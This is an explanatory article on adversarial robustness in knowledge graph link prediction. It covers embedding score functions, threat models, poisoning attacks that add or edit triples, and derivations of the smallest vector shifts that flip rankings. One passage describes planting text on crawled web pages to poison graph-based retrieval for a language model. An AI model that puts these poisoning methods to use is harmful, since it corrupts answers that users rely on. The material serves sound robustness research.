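# Adversarial robustness of knowledge graph completion: how changes to entity and relation embeddings alter link prediction

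## How a knowledge graph model answers a query

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as triples (h, r, t), where a relation r links a head entity h to a tail entity t, as in (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). Search engines, recommender systems, banks and drug researchers use knowledge graphs, nearly all of which have gaps. Knowledge graph completion, or link prediction, is the task of filling these gaps. A trained model takes a triple with one part missing, such as (Marie Curie, born in, ?), and ranks every entity in the graph as a candidate answer. Research on adversarial robustness examines how small a deliberately chosen change to the model's numbers or its data can be and still push a wrong entity to the top of the ranking.

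A graph small enough to print might hold these seven triples:

- (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw)
- (Marie Curie, won award, Nobel Prize in Physics)
- (Marie Curie, won award, Franklin Medal)
- (Pierre Curie, married to, Marie Curie)
- (Pierre Curie, born in, Paris)
- (Warsaw, city in, Poland)
- (Paris, city in, France)

The graph has eight entities and four relations, and it omits many facts, such as Marie Curie's Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, use a similar Curie entry to show how gaps arise. The websites and textbooks behind a graph are incomplete, some documents are out of reach, extraction software misses many facts in text, and human editors run out of time. Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, cite counts from 2014 and 2015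 in which more than 66% of the people in Freebase and DBpedia, two large public graphs, had no recorded birthplace. Most large graphs therefore use an open-world assumption, under which a missing triple is unknown and may well be true.

A model can fill a gap in the graph because known facts can be evidence for missing ones. Someone born in Warsaw, a city in Poland, is probably a Polish citizen. But as Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016) point out in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*, a person born in Athens is not always Greek, so a model has to weigh such evidence instead of treating it as a rule.

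### From vectors to scores

Embedding models are still the main approach to link prediction, according to *Link Prediction or Perdition* (Méroué, Gandon and Monnin, 2026). Such a model stores a list of numbers, called a vector or embedding, for every entity and usually for every relation. A score function turns the vectors of h, r and t into one number that measures how plausible the triple is. Some newer models also read text descriptions of the entities, but the classic ones use only the triples. Below, h, r and t stand for both the vectors and the things they represent.

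The simplest score function comes from Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, who introduced the model TransE in 2013. TransE treats a relation as a step through space. Start at h, add r, and for a true triple you should land near t:

score(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

The bars stand for length, so the score is minus the distance between the point where the step lands and the candidate answer. Suppose each vector has two numbers, with Marie Curie at (0, 1), "born in" equal to (0.8, −0.3), Warsaw at (0.8, 0.6) and Paris at (0.6, 0.8). The step from Marie Curie lands at (0.8, 0.7). Warsaw is 0.10 away from that point and Paris is 0.22 away, so their scores are −0.10 and −0.22, and the model ranks Warsaw above Paris. Warsaw's lead of 0.12 is the score gap, and an attack on this answer succeeds when it makes the gap negative.

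DistMult, from Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, multiplies where TransE adds. It takes the first number of each of the three vectors and multiplies them together, does the same for the second numbers and so on, and sums the products:

score(h, r, t) = h₁r₁t₁ + h₂r₂t₂ + … + hₖrₖtₖ

In DistMult, the relation vector sets how much agreement between head and tail on each coordinate counts toward the score. Because multiplication ignores order, (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) and (Warsaw, born in, Marie Curie) always get the same score. Yang and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, but DistMult still did better than TransE in their tests on FB15k, a sample of Freebase, ranking the right entity in the top ten for 57.7% of queries against TransE's 53.9%. Ranking partly hides the flaw because a query with Marie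 Curie as its head never compares those two triples.

ComplEx, the model of Trouillon and colleagues, repairs this by using complex numbers, which have the form a + bi with i² = −1. The formula is DistMult's with one change. It uses the conjugate of the tail, written t̄, which flips the sign of the b part, and then keeps only the real part of the sum:

score(h, r, t) = Re(h₁r₁t̄₁ + h₂r₂t̄₂ + … + hₖrₖt̄ₖ)

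Swapping the two entities in a triple can change its score, even with a single coordinate. With h = 1, r = i and t = i, the triple (h, r, t) scores 1 · i · (−i) = 1, while the reversed triple (t, r, h) scores i · i · 1 = −1. If r is a real number, both orders score the same, so one formula can model both directional relations such as "born in" and symmetric ones such as "married to".

Two other models common in robustness experiments are RotatE and ConvE. RotatE, by Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019), also uses complex numbers, but a relation rotates each coordinate of the head by some angle, and the score is the negative of the distance from the rotated head to the tail. ConvE, by Dettmers and colleagues, reshapes the vectors of h and r into small grids and runs a convolution over them, as an image-recognition network would. It then takes the dot product of the result and the vector of t, multiplying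 matching numbers and adding the products.

Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, sort these models by how the three vectors meet. TransE is additive. DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE are multiplicative. (RotatE fits neither label neatly, since it multiplies h by r and then measures a distance.) A little algebra shows what the difference amounts to. TransE keeps every entity vector at length 1, and with that constraint the squared distance expands to

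‖h + r − t‖² = 2 + ‖r‖² + 2 h·r − 2 (h + r)·t

For a given query, h and r are fixed, so only the last term differs between candidates. TransE therefore ranks candidates by the dot product of their embeddings with h + r, and DistMult by the dot product with (h₁r₁, h₂r₂, …). The relation shifts every head by the same vector in TransE, whereas in DistMult it stretches, shrinks or flips each coordinate of the head.

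TransE has trouble with queries that have many right answers. It computes a single point for (Marie Curie, won award, ?), and the embeddings of all her awards have to lie near that point. Yang and colleagues tested TransE and DistMult on a set of frequent Freebase relations. For one-to-many relations, TransE ranked the right tail in its top ten 17.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% for DistMult. For one-to-one relations the two were close, at 68.7% and 73.7%.

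### How training places the vectors

The vectors start out random. Training moves them until true triples score above false ones, but the graph contains no false triples, so the training program has to generate them. It usually takes a true triple and replaces its head or its tail, but not both, with a random entity. For example, (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) might become (Marie Curie, born in, Paris).

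For each such pair TransE computes a loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = max(0, γ + distance of the true triple − distance of the false triple)

The margin γ is how much better the true triple should score than the false one. Bordes and colleagues set it to 1 on FB15k. With the toy vectors above, the loss is 1 + 0.10 − 0.22 = 0.88, so the next training step moves the vectors for Marie Curie, "born in" and Warsaw to bring the landing point nearer to Warsaw, and moves Paris away from that point. Once the false triple scores worse by the full margin, the loss is zero and the pair no longer changes the vectors. Entity vectors must have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the loss just by making them longer.

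Each entity has a single vector, whether it appears as head or tail. Four of the seven triples in the example graph contain Marie Curie, and each pulls her vector toward a position where that triple would score well. These positions are near a point one "born in" step before Warsaw, near a point one "won award" step before each prize, and one "married to" step beyond Pierre. The false triples also push on her vector. Its final position is a compromise among all these forces, so adding or deleting a single triple changes it. An attacker who can edit facts but not vectors can therefore still influence the vectors, and this should work best on entities with few triples, where each triple has a larger share of the pull.

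A made-up false triple may actually be true. The example graph doesn't include Marie Curie's Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so if a triple about another winner added that prize to the graph, the recipe could produce (Marie Curie, won award, Nobel Prize in Chemistry) and train the model to score it low. Bhardwaj (2022) notes in *Adversarial Robustness of Representation Learning for Knowledge Graphs* that practitioners mostly accept this risk, because real graphs are so sparse that a random replacement seldom produces a true fact.

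Later models kept the principle but changed how false triples were sampled. Sun and colleagues gave more weight to false triples that the current model scores highly, reasoning that obviously false ones contribute little to training. Dettmers and colleagues dropped sampling and scored each pair (h, r) against all entities at once. This cut the time for a full evaluation of a convolutional model on FB15k from 3.34 hours to 35 seconds.

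### Ranking the candidates

To test a model, researchers hold back some triples during training and turn each one into two entity queries. For (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw), the first query is (Marie Curie, born in, ?). The model scores the triple with every entity in the graph as its tail, including entities that aren't places, such as the Franklin Medal. Sorting these scores from high to low gives Warsaw's rank. The second query, (?, born in, Warsaw), ranks Marie Curie among all possible heads in the same way. Some studies also rank relations, using queries of the form (h, ?, t).

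A query can have more than one right answer, which complicates ranking. Suppose the test triple is (Marie Curie, won award, Nobel Prize in Physics) and the training data contains the triple for her Franklin Medal. A model that ranks the medal first and the Nobel Prize second has made no mistake, yet the prize gets rank 2. Bordes and colleagues proposed filtered ranking, which became the standard remedy. It removes every other candidate that would form a triple already in the training, validation or test data (validation data are the triples set aside for tuning the model) before the rank is computed. In this example, the prize moves up to rank 1. On FB15k, filtering lowered the average rank of the right answer under TransE from 243 to 125.

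Filtering can remove only recorded true answers. If a model ranks the Nobel Prize in Chemistry above the one in Physics, and the chemistry triple is in none of the three sets, the evaluation counts a correct answer as an error.

An evaluation also needs a rule for ties, because some models give wrong entities exactly the same score as the right one. The right answer's rank then depends on where the program places it within the tied group. ConvE seems unaffected by the choice of rule. *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2019) reports the same ConvE result on the benchmark WN18RR whether the right answer is placed at the top of the tied group, at the bottom or at random.

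Two summary numbers appear in almost every experiment. MRR, the mean reciprocal rank, averages 1 divided by the rank. Hits@k is the share of queries whose right answer is among the first k. Take three queries with ranks 1, 2 and 10:

MRR = (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/10) / 3 = 1.6 / 3 ≈ 0.53

Hits@1 = 1/3 ≈ 0.33

Hits@10 for the same queries is 1, since all three answers rank in the top ten. MRR is most sensitive to changes at the top of the list. If the first answer slips from rank 1 to rank 2, MRR drops by 0.17. If the third slips from 10 to 11, MRR drops by only 0.003, but Hits@10 falls by a third. The choice of measure can therefore affect how severe an attack looks and which model looks best. *When Metrics Disagree* (Gul and Bhat, 2026) describes how a model that leads on MRR may fall behind on Hits@1.

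### The two standard benchmarks

Most of the robustness experiments use the datasets FB15k-237 and WN18RR. Toutanova and Chen made FB15k-237 from Freebase in *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference*. It holds general knowledge, such as facts about people, films and places. Dettmers and colleagues made WN18RR from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between their meanings. Both replaced older versions in which many test answers had leaked into the training data.

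| | FB15k-237 | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | 14,541 | 40,943 |
| Relations | 237 | 11 |
| Training triples | 272,115 | 86,835 |
| Validation triples | 17,535 | 3,034 |
| Test triples | 20,466 | 3,134 |
| All triples | 310,116 | 93,003 |

Bhardwaj's thesis uses slightly smaller versions, with 14,505 and 40,559 entities. These have the same number of training triples but differ in the validation and test triples.

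An average entity appears in about 37 training triples in FB15k-237 and about 4 in WN18RR. By the reasoning above about pulls, editing one fact should move a typical entity's vector much further in WN18RR.

In 2026, Méroué and colleagues trained seven models on both datasets and a third graph, several times each, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting vectors and the order of the triples. MRR barely changed between runs, but individual predictions did, and models with high MRR were not reliably more stable. A different answer to one query after retraining on edited data is therefore weak evidence that the edit caused the change, unless the experiment also reports how often the answer changes after retraining on unedited data.

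## What counts as an adversarial perturbation

A perturbation is adversarial when a person, or a search program they run, picks it from a limited set of changes because it makes the model's answers worse. A new random seed also changes some of a model's predictions, but nobody chooses those changes. *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Sharma, Kouagou and Ngonga Ngomo, 2025) turns this idea into a formula that compares a model's expected loss before and after a change to the graph or the vectors. The model is adversarially robust if the ratio of the two losses stays within a fixed bound, ideally close to 1, for every change smaller than some limit Δ. One change under the limit that pushes the ratio outside the bound is enough to break the condition. The formula requires a way to measure the size of a change, which the paper leaves open for changes to a graph.

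### Describing an attack

Bhardwaj describes an attack by its threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. It helps to split the attacker's capabilities into what the attacker changes and when the change takes effect.

| What changes | Example | When | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | Marie Curie's vector moves from (0, 1) to (0.1, 1) | Training or use | Length of the shift, here 0.1 |
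| Triple | The graph gains (Marie Curie, born in, Paris) or loses a fact | Training | Number of edits |
| Label | Training treats (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) as false | Training | Number of flipped labels |
| Query | (Marie Curie, born in, ?) becomes (Marie Curie, lived in, ?) | Use | Number of replaced parts |
| Text | A sentence in Marie Curie's description changes | Training or use | Number of changed words |

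Most attacks on link prediction are poisoning attacks on triples. Bhardwaj writes the attacker's task as two nested problems:

choose the edited graph G′ that maximizes harm(θ′), where θ′ minimizes the training loss on G′

Here θ′ denotes the model's parameters after training on the edited graph, and the harm might be the drop in the scores of the attacker's target triples. Measuring the exact harm of one candidate edit takes a full training run, and there are too many candidates to test this way. In Bhardwaj's version of FB15k-237, a single head entity has 237 × 14,505, or about 3.4 million, possible triples. Attackers therefore estimate the effect of an edit, so a failed attack may only mean that the estimate was poor.

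Bhardwaj rules out evasion attacks on embedding models. These models compute scores from stored vectors alone, so editing the graph after training does not affect the scores until someone retrains the model. Bhardwaj also assumes that the attacker cannot change the vectors directly. Under that threat model, shifting a vector can measure how fragile a ranking is, but it is not a realistic attack.

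The case against evasion is weaker for systems that read a graph each time they answer. In graph-based retrieval-augmented generation, software extracts a graph from documents and a language model answers questions from the parts it retrieves. *KEPo* (2026) assumes an attacker who plants text on web pages that the software will crawl. The attack works as soon as the system retrieves the planted material, with no retraining. *KEPo* calls this poisoning, but under the definitions used here it is closer to evasion, since the language model is already trained and only its input changes. Such an attack may need very little text, since in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) rewriting a few passages is enough to change the extracted graph.

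Attacks are usually called white-box if the attacker has full access to the model and its vectors, and black-box if the attacker has no access. Bhardwaj assumes the attacker has full access, although real attackers rarely do, because this gives a worst-case estimate. The choice follows Kerckhoffs' principle from computer security, which holds that a system should stay secure even if its design is public.

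An attacker between these extremes can only send triples to a prediction service and read the scores it returns. Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, in *When Confidence Turns Against You*, study this case and use "black-box" for attackers who have only the training graph. Banerjee, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on Knowledge Graphs*, also let their attacker read scores, but they call the attack black-box. Because the two papers use the term differently, a reader comparing attacks has to check what each attacker could see.

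Bhardwaj studies targeted attacks, giving the example of fraudsters who want an insurer's model to miss particular links. To make a model miss (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw), an attacker can lower that triple's score or raise the score of a decoy, a false triple such as (Marie Curie, born in, Paris), to narrow the gap between their scores. Bhardwaj's thesis also uses "decoy" in this sense, but Sharma and colleagues use it for the triples the attacker adds. An untargeted attack aims to lower MRR over the whole test set.

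The results of the two kinds of attack are hard to compare. Bhardwaj attacks only triples that the original model ranked first, or in the top ten when the attack adds triples. A large fall in MRR on those targets does not measure the effect on queries that the model already got wrong.

### Why an edited fact has no obvious size

In image recognition, an attacker can change every pixel too slightly for a person to see, which hides the attack. The picture still shows the same thing, so its correct label stays the same, and a model that changes its answer has made an error. *Mind The Margins* (Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains why this doesn't carry over to knowledge graphs. Entities are discrete, so an attacker can't move Warsaw slightly towards Paris. Editing a triple means adding it, deleting it or replacing one of its parts, and any of these can change what the graph means.

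Vectors do allow small changes, and Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising*, give a way to say how small is safe. They add random noise with standard deviation σ to a query many times and count how often the model still returns the right entity. If that share is at least p, and p is above one half, the certified radius is

radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1, a model that is right in 84% of noisy trials has a radius of about 0.10, and one that is right in 98% has a radius of about 0.21. No shift shorter than the radius, even a worst-case shift, changes the answer. Strictly, the guarantee covers the answer that the model gives most often under noise, which may differ from its answer without noise.

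Length still isn't a perfect measure. Models store vectors on different scales, so Song and colleagues divide the radius by σ, which they set from the size of each model's numbers. Retraining also rearranges the space. Méroué and colleagues trained two DistMult models on FB15k-237 with different seeds and found that an entity kept on average only 5.6 of its 10 nearest neighbours from one model to the other. And a person can't look at a vector and judge whether it still represents Marie Curie, so a short shift isn't "unnoticeable" the way a faint change to a picture is.

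### Four hard cases

An altered query tests robustness only if it keeps its meaning, as when a relation is reworded. The answer to (Albert Einstein, born in, ?) is Ulm. Replacing Einstein with Pierre-Simon Laplace asks a different question, whose answer is Beaumont-en-Auge, so a model should change its answer and the swap is not an adversarial perturbation. Swapping in someone with the same birthplace doesn't qualify either. Marie Curie and Benoit Mandelbrot were both born in Warsaw, but a model can easily have learned one of those facts and not the other.

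Adding the false but plausible triple (Marie Curie, born in, Paris) to the training data counts as an adversarial perturbation if an attacker chose it to do harm. The correct answer is still Warsaw, so a model that now ranks Paris first is wrong. But this is a weak test, because training raises the score of every triple in the graph, true or false. Bhardwaj therefore doesn't let the attacker add the false triple directly. The attacker must add other triples that lead the model to infer it, so a successful attack shows that the error spreads beyond the added triples.

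Adding a true fact that the graph lacks, such as Marie Curie's Nobel Prize in Chemistry, is usually a repair rather than an adversarial perturbation. In *Mind The Margins*, Memariani and colleagues enlarged the training sets of seven graphs by 2% to 10% with triples made by replacing the tails of existing ones. The largest drops in MRR came mostly from tails that the original model had scored low for the same query. The largest gains, up to 7.4% for ComplEx on FB15k-237, came most often from the tails it had scored highest. Memariani and colleagues suggest that some of these additions were missing true facts, but they didn't check this. Each reported gain is the best result from six ways of choosing triples, so the smaller gains may be due to chance.

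Adding true triples to a knowledge graph can still be an attack. Someone who wanted Paris to outrank Warsaw might add many true facts about scientists born in Paris. If the ranking flipped, the edits would meet the definition, and fact-checking them would not expose the attack.

Random noise is not adversarial because nobody selects it for its effect. Sharma and colleagues discuss it under non-adversarial robustness, the ability to cope with accidental errors. However, their survey also lists experiments by Kapoor and colleagues that replace parts of randomly chosen triples as untargeted attacks. Under the definition used here, those experiments measure resistance to noise.

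Random edits are most useful as a baseline for judging whether choosing the edits adds damage. In tests of their score-reading attack, Memariani and colleagues corrupted 2% of the training triples, either at random or from a chosen band of the model's scores, and repeated each run with six seeds. For the model TransH on KINSHIP, a small graph of family ties, random edits cut MRR by 3.2% and chosen edits by 10.5%. For QMult on WN18RR, random edits cut it by 1.4% and chosen edits by only 0.5%, even though the chosen edits came from the most damaging of ten score bands.

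### Substitutes for "too small to notice"

Since an edited fact has no natural size, researchers limit attackers in other ways, most commonly with a budget of edits. A budget is easy to state and makes attacks comparable, but it counts (Warsaw, married to, Franklin Medal), which any editor would spot, the same as a believable false birthplace. A budget given as a percentage can also sound smaller than it is, since 2% of the training triples in FB15k-237 is about 5,400 edits. Even a few edits can have a large effect, especially in a graph as sparse as WN18RR.

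Another approach is to place the edits several links away from the target triple. *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2019) does this because it assumes that a careful user will check only the facts that involve that triple's head or tail. Such a check would miss the edits, but an editor who reviews every new triple would still see them.

Attackers can also limit themselves to adding triples that make sense. *MaSS* (2023) adds chains of facts that point toward a false conclusion, and each fact must respect the types its relation allows, so a "born in" triple always links a person to a place. To support the false birthplace, a chain might say that Marie Curie had a sibling and that the sibling was born in Paris. Both facts pass a type check, though a biography would show that the chain is false. *MaSS* also requires the model to keep working normally on other queries,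 so someone watching only average accuracy would miss the attack, though someone reading the list of recent edits could still see it.

Banerjee and colleagues limit an attack by its exposure risk instead of its number of edits. The risk of adding a triple is 1 minus the plausibility score that the clean model gives it, and the risk of a set of edits is the sum or the maximum of the individual risks. They tested this on 100 test facts drawn from the 500 that the model scored as most plausible. For TransE on FB15k, the clean model's MRR on these facts was 0.33. An earlier attack with no risk limit lowered it to 0.27, and theirs did the same with 80% of that attack's total risk. With 70%, MRR fell only to 0.30.

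The weakness of this measure is that it uses the model under attack as the detector. It accepts false triples that fit the model's existing patterns and flags true ones that don't, so low risk means only that a triple fits those patterns.

Researchers also disagree about deletions. Banerjee and colleagues exclude them because earlier work on ordinary graphs found removals very easy to detect, while Bhardwaj uses them throughout one set of attacks. Which view is right probably depends on what the defender can see. One more missing triple is hard to notice in a finished graph that already lacks thousands, but a deletion is as visible as an addition in an edit history.

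### Other uses of the word "adversarial"

Papers on knowledge graphs also use "adversarial" for two kinds of training. In adversarial training in the strict sense, the training program itself plays the attacker. At each step it looks for the worst small change it can make to the input, then adjusts the model to do well despite it:

minimize over θ the largest loss(θ, e + δ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here e is a vector, δ is the shift and ε is the maximum length of the shift. The method aims for robustness only against the kind and size of change used in training. Song and colleagues train on random noise instead, so their method is related to this one but not an example of it. Sharma and colleagues found few defences of either kind when they searched the literature in September 2024, and only one paper that defends embedding models against deliberate attacks. That paper trains on adversarially made triples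 and filters suspicious ones out of the graph.

The other use concerns the false triples that all embedding models need for training. Cai and Wang (2017), in *KBGAN*, point out that random replacement mostly produces absurd triples such as (New Orleans, located in, Barack Obama), which a model can reject by type alone. It would learn more from a plausible one such as (New Orleans, located in, Florida). KBGAN trains two models together to find such triples. For each true triple, a generator, either DistMult or ComplEx, scores 20 random false candidates and picks one, favouring those it scores as more plausible. The other model, such as TransE, then learns to score the true triple above the one picked. The generator's reward is higher when the second model rates its choice as more plausible, so it gradually learns to pick harder examples. Cai and Wang keep the candidate list short because the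 hardest "false" triples in an incomplete graph are often true.

In KBGAN, using ComplEx as the generator raised TransE's MRR on FB15k-237 from 0.242 to 0.278. Sun and colleagues' self-adversarial negative sampling, which gives more weight to high-scoring false triples when training RotatE, has the same purpose. Neither is a robustness method. KBGAN's "adversary" is part of the training program, nobody tampers with the facts, and Cai and Wang measured accuracy only on models trained on unaltered graphs.

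## How a shift in one vector changes the ranking

A wrong entity overtakes the right one when the score gap between them falls to zero. For the simpler score functions, a few lines of algebra give the shortest vector shift that closes this gap. The same algebra also gives the other answers this shift changes, and how much less damage a random shift of the same length does.

### Derivation for TransE

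The derivation is easiest with squared distance, score = −‖h + r − t‖², the form that *Learning Representations of Entities and Relations* (2022) gives for TransE. Squaring changes the gaps between scores but keeps the candidates in the same order, so the shift that flips a ranking is the same with or without the square.

Let t be the right tail, t′ a wrong one that ranks below it, and q = h + r the landing point. The gap between the two candidates is

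gap = ‖q − t′‖² − ‖q − t‖²

Expanding both squares produces ‖q‖² twice with opposite signs, so it cancels and leaves

gap = 2 q·(t − t′) + ‖t′‖² − ‖t‖²

Now add a shift δ to the landing point. Only the first term contains q, so

new gap = gap + 2 δ·(t − t′)

For two vectors of given lengths, the dot product is lowest when they point in opposite directions. The worst-case shift therefore points from t towards t′, and it lowers the gap by 2‖δ‖‖t − t′‖. Setting the new gap to zero gives

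smallest shift = gap / (2‖t − t′‖)

A shift of exactly this length makes the two entities tie, and a longer shift in the same direction puts t′ ahead. Adding δ to either h or r moves h + r by δ, so the same formula applies to both vectors.

The smallest shift given by the formula is the distance from the landing point to the straight line halfway between t and t′, where every point is equally far from both. In higher dimensions, this line becomes a flat surface. In the earlier toy example, Marie Curie's landing point is at (0.8, 0.7), Warsaw is at (0.8, 0.6) and Paris is at (0.6, 0.8). The squared distances from the landing point to the two cities are 0.01 and 0.05, a gap of 0.04. The cities are 0.283 apart, so a shift of 0.071 is enough to make them equally distant.

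The formula assumes straight-line distance, but Bordes and colleagues got their best results on FB15k and WordNet with L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between coordinates. Under L1 the boundary between the candidates bends, so the formula no longer holds exactly. A weaker rule covers both kinds of distance. Moving the landing point changes its distance to any candidate by at most the length of the move, so t′ cannot pass t until the move is at least half the difference between their unsquared distances.

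TransE keeps entity vectors at length 1, so a shifted h usually has to be rescaled, which undoes any part of the shift parallel to h. TransE does not limit the length of relation vectors.

### Derivation for DistMult

Write r ⊙ t for the vector (r₁t₁, r₂t₂, …), which multiplies two vectors number by number. DistMult's gap is then

gap = h · (r ⊙ (t − t′))

Adding δ to h adds δ · (r ⊙ (t − t′)) to the gap. The argument about opposite directions applies again, and gives

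smallest shift in h = gap / ‖r ⊙ (t − t′)‖

The order of multiplication makes no difference, so the gap also equals r · (h ⊙ (t − t′)), and

smallest shift in r = gap / ‖h ⊙ (t − t′)‖

In DistMult, unlike in TransE, the lengths of r ⊙ (t − t′) and h ⊙ (t − t′) generally differ. Suppose h = (4, 2.5), r = (1, 2), t = (0.5, 0.1) and t′ = (0.2, 0.3). The right entity scores 2.5 and the wrong one 2.3, so the gap is 0.2. The vector r ⊙ (t − t′) is (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5, so the smallest shift in h that closes the gap is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The vector h ⊙ (t − t′) is (1.2, −0.5), which has length 1.3, so a shift of about 0.15 in r is enough. The shift in r can be smaller because DistMult multiplies it by the entries of h, which are larger than those of r.

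The DistMult formulas also apply to ComplEx if lengths are computed with the absolute values of the complex numbers. The TransE formula for a shift in h applies to RotatE if its distance is squared, because rotating a shift doesn't change its length. The formula for r does not apply to RotatE, because a relation there can only change its angles.

All of these are cases of a rule that *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives for image classifiers. The paper starts with a linear classifier, which scores each class by taking the dot product of the input with that class's weight vector and adding a constant. The length of the smallest input shift that makes one class overtake another is the gap between their scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. An entity query is a classifier with one class per entity. When h moves, the weight vector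 of candidate t is r ⊙ t in DistMult and 2t in TransE, because TransE's other terms are either constants or the same for every candidate.

The rule computes this ratio for every wrong class and takes the smallest, which is not always the ratio for the second-ranked class.

### A worked example with two queries

Query A has its head at (0, 0) and uses the relation vector (1, 0), so the landing point is (1, 0). The right answer is at (1, 0.2) and a rival is at (1, −0.5). Their squared distances from the landing point are 0.04 and 0.25, a gap of 0.21. The candidates are 0.7 apart, so the smallest shift that closes the gap is 0.21 / (2 × 0.7) = 0.15. This is the distance from the landing point down to the line halfway between the candidates.

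Another wrong entity at (1, 0.3) would be 0.3 from the landing point, so it would take second place and push the rival at (1, −0.5) down to third. Its score gap to the right answer is only 0.05, but it lies 0.1 from the right answer, so the formula gives a required shift of 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25. The third-place entity needs a smaller shift to reach the top. The right answer and the new entity have almost the same vector, so most shifts raise or lower their scores together. A small score gap on its own is therefore a poor guide to how fragile an answer is.

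Query B uses the same relation with a different head, at (2, 0). Its landing point is (3, 0), its right answer is at (3, 0.1) and its rival is at (3, −0.3). The gap is 0.08 and the smallest shift is 0.08 / (2 × 0.4) = 0.10. The table shows how adding the vector (0, −0.16) to the head of query A or to the relation affects both queries. Each cell gives the distance to the right answer, then the distance to the rival.

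| | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.20, 0.50 | 0.10, 0.30 |
| Shift added to the head of A | 0.36, 0.34 | 0.10, 0.30 |
| Shift added to the relation | 0.36, 0.34 | 0.26, 0.14 |

The head shift flips query A and leaves query B alone. The relation shift, which is no longer, flips both.

The relation shift breaks both queries because both rivals happen to lie below their right answers. If query B had its right answer at (3, −0.1) and its rival at (3, 0.3), the shift would put the landing point 0.06 from the right answer and 0.46 from the rival, a wider margin than before. A single relation shift can break many queries at once only if their rivals lie in roughly the same direction from their right answers.

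### What else moves with the vector

The vector of Marie Curie is used in two kinds of query. In (Marie Curie, born in, ?) it helps to set the landing point, and in (Warsaw, birthplace of, ?) it is one of the candidates. Shifting it to change the results of the first kind of query also changes her position among the candidates in the second.

The formulas are different when a candidate moves. In TransE, the smallest shift that demotes the right answer moves it straight away from the landing point until it is as far away as the rival. In query A that takes a shift of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and moving the rival closer instead takes the same amount. In DistMult, moving a candidate by δ changes the score gap by δ · (h ⊙ r), so the smallest shift that closes the gap is the gap divided by ‖h ⊙ r‖. In the DistMult example, h ⊙ r is (4, 5), with length 6.4, and a shift of 0.03 is enough.

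| Vector that moves | TransE, squared distance | DistMult |
|---|---|---|
| Head h, in a tail query | gap / (2‖t − t′‖) | gap / ‖r ⊙ (t − t′)‖ |
| Relation r | gap / (2‖t − t′‖) | gap / ‖h ⊙ (t − t′)‖ |
| Candidate t or t′ | ‖h + r − t′‖ − ‖h + r − t‖ | gap / ‖h ⊙ r‖ |

Moving a candidate's vector has the widest side effects, since every entity is a candidate in every entity query. FB15k-237 allows about 6.9 million such queries, counting each entity paired with each relation in both directions. A shift that lifts Paris above Warsaw for Marie Curie will also lift it in some of the other rankings and lower it in others. Most of these changes do not matter, because Paris stays thousands of places from the top. Some entities are much more exposed than others, though. *A Benchmarking Study of Embedding-based Entity Alignment for Knowledge Graphs* (2020), which matches entities between two graphs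 by their vectors, found that a large share of entities were never the nearest neighbour of anything, while others, called hubs, were the nearest neighbour of several entities. If the same holds for landing points, a shift that turns an entity into a hub would put it first for many queries the attacker did not target.

A relation vector is used in every query that names the relation, though it is never a candidate answer in entity queries. An average relation appears in about 570 test queries in WN18RR and about 170 in FB15k-237, counting both head and tail queries. In TransE, changing the relation vector moves the landing points for head and tail queries in opposite directions. The model answers (?, r, t) by looking for heads near t − r, so adding (0, −0.16) to r moves the landing point for head queries up by 0.16. In the worked example, both head queries keep their right answers because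 no other entity is close enough to outrank them.

### Worst-case and random shifts

Most of a shift in a random direction does not affect the gap between two candidates. In TransE and DistMult, the change in the gap depends only on the part of the shift that lies along one direction, the difference between the two candidates' embeddings (multiplied coordinate by coordinate by r or h in DistMult). If a random shift in d dimensions has length 1, the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/d. The part along any given direction is therefore typically about 1/√d long, and it is as likely to widen the gap as to narrow it.

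With 100 numbers per vector, a random shift therefore has about a tenth of the worst-case effect. If query A were in 100 dimensions instead of 2, a random shift would have to be about 1.5 long to give the rival a one-in-six chance of overtaking. That is ten times the length of the smallest shift that can change the ranking. A longer random shift could not raise the chance above one half, because half of all directions lead away from the rival.

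Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version. To change a linear classifier's answer, a random shift must, with high probability, be longer than the worst-case shift by a factor of the order of √d. If the attacker can pick the best shift within a random m-dimensional subspace, the factor is about √(d/m). With d = 200 and m = 8, the attacker controls only 4% of the dimensions but needs a shift only about five times the worst-case length. Someone who edits facts is arguably in a similar position, since a few added triples can pull an entity's vector in only a few directions, although those directions are not random.

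Link prediction has far more classes than most classification tasks. Each query in FB15k-237 has 14,540 wrong candidates, and a random shift succeeds if any one of them outranks the correct entity. In the extreme case where all of them were equally easy to reach and lay in unrelated directions, the candidate helped most by a random shift in 100 dimensions would gain about 0.4 of the worst-case effect, compared with 0.1 for a single candidate. In a trained model only a few candidates are usually close, so the true figure should fall between these two. The guarantee in the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues weakens as the number of classes grows. With 14,541 classes and 100 dimensions, the guarantee (at 95% probability) is only that a random shift must be at least 1.7 times as long as the worst-case one to succeed.

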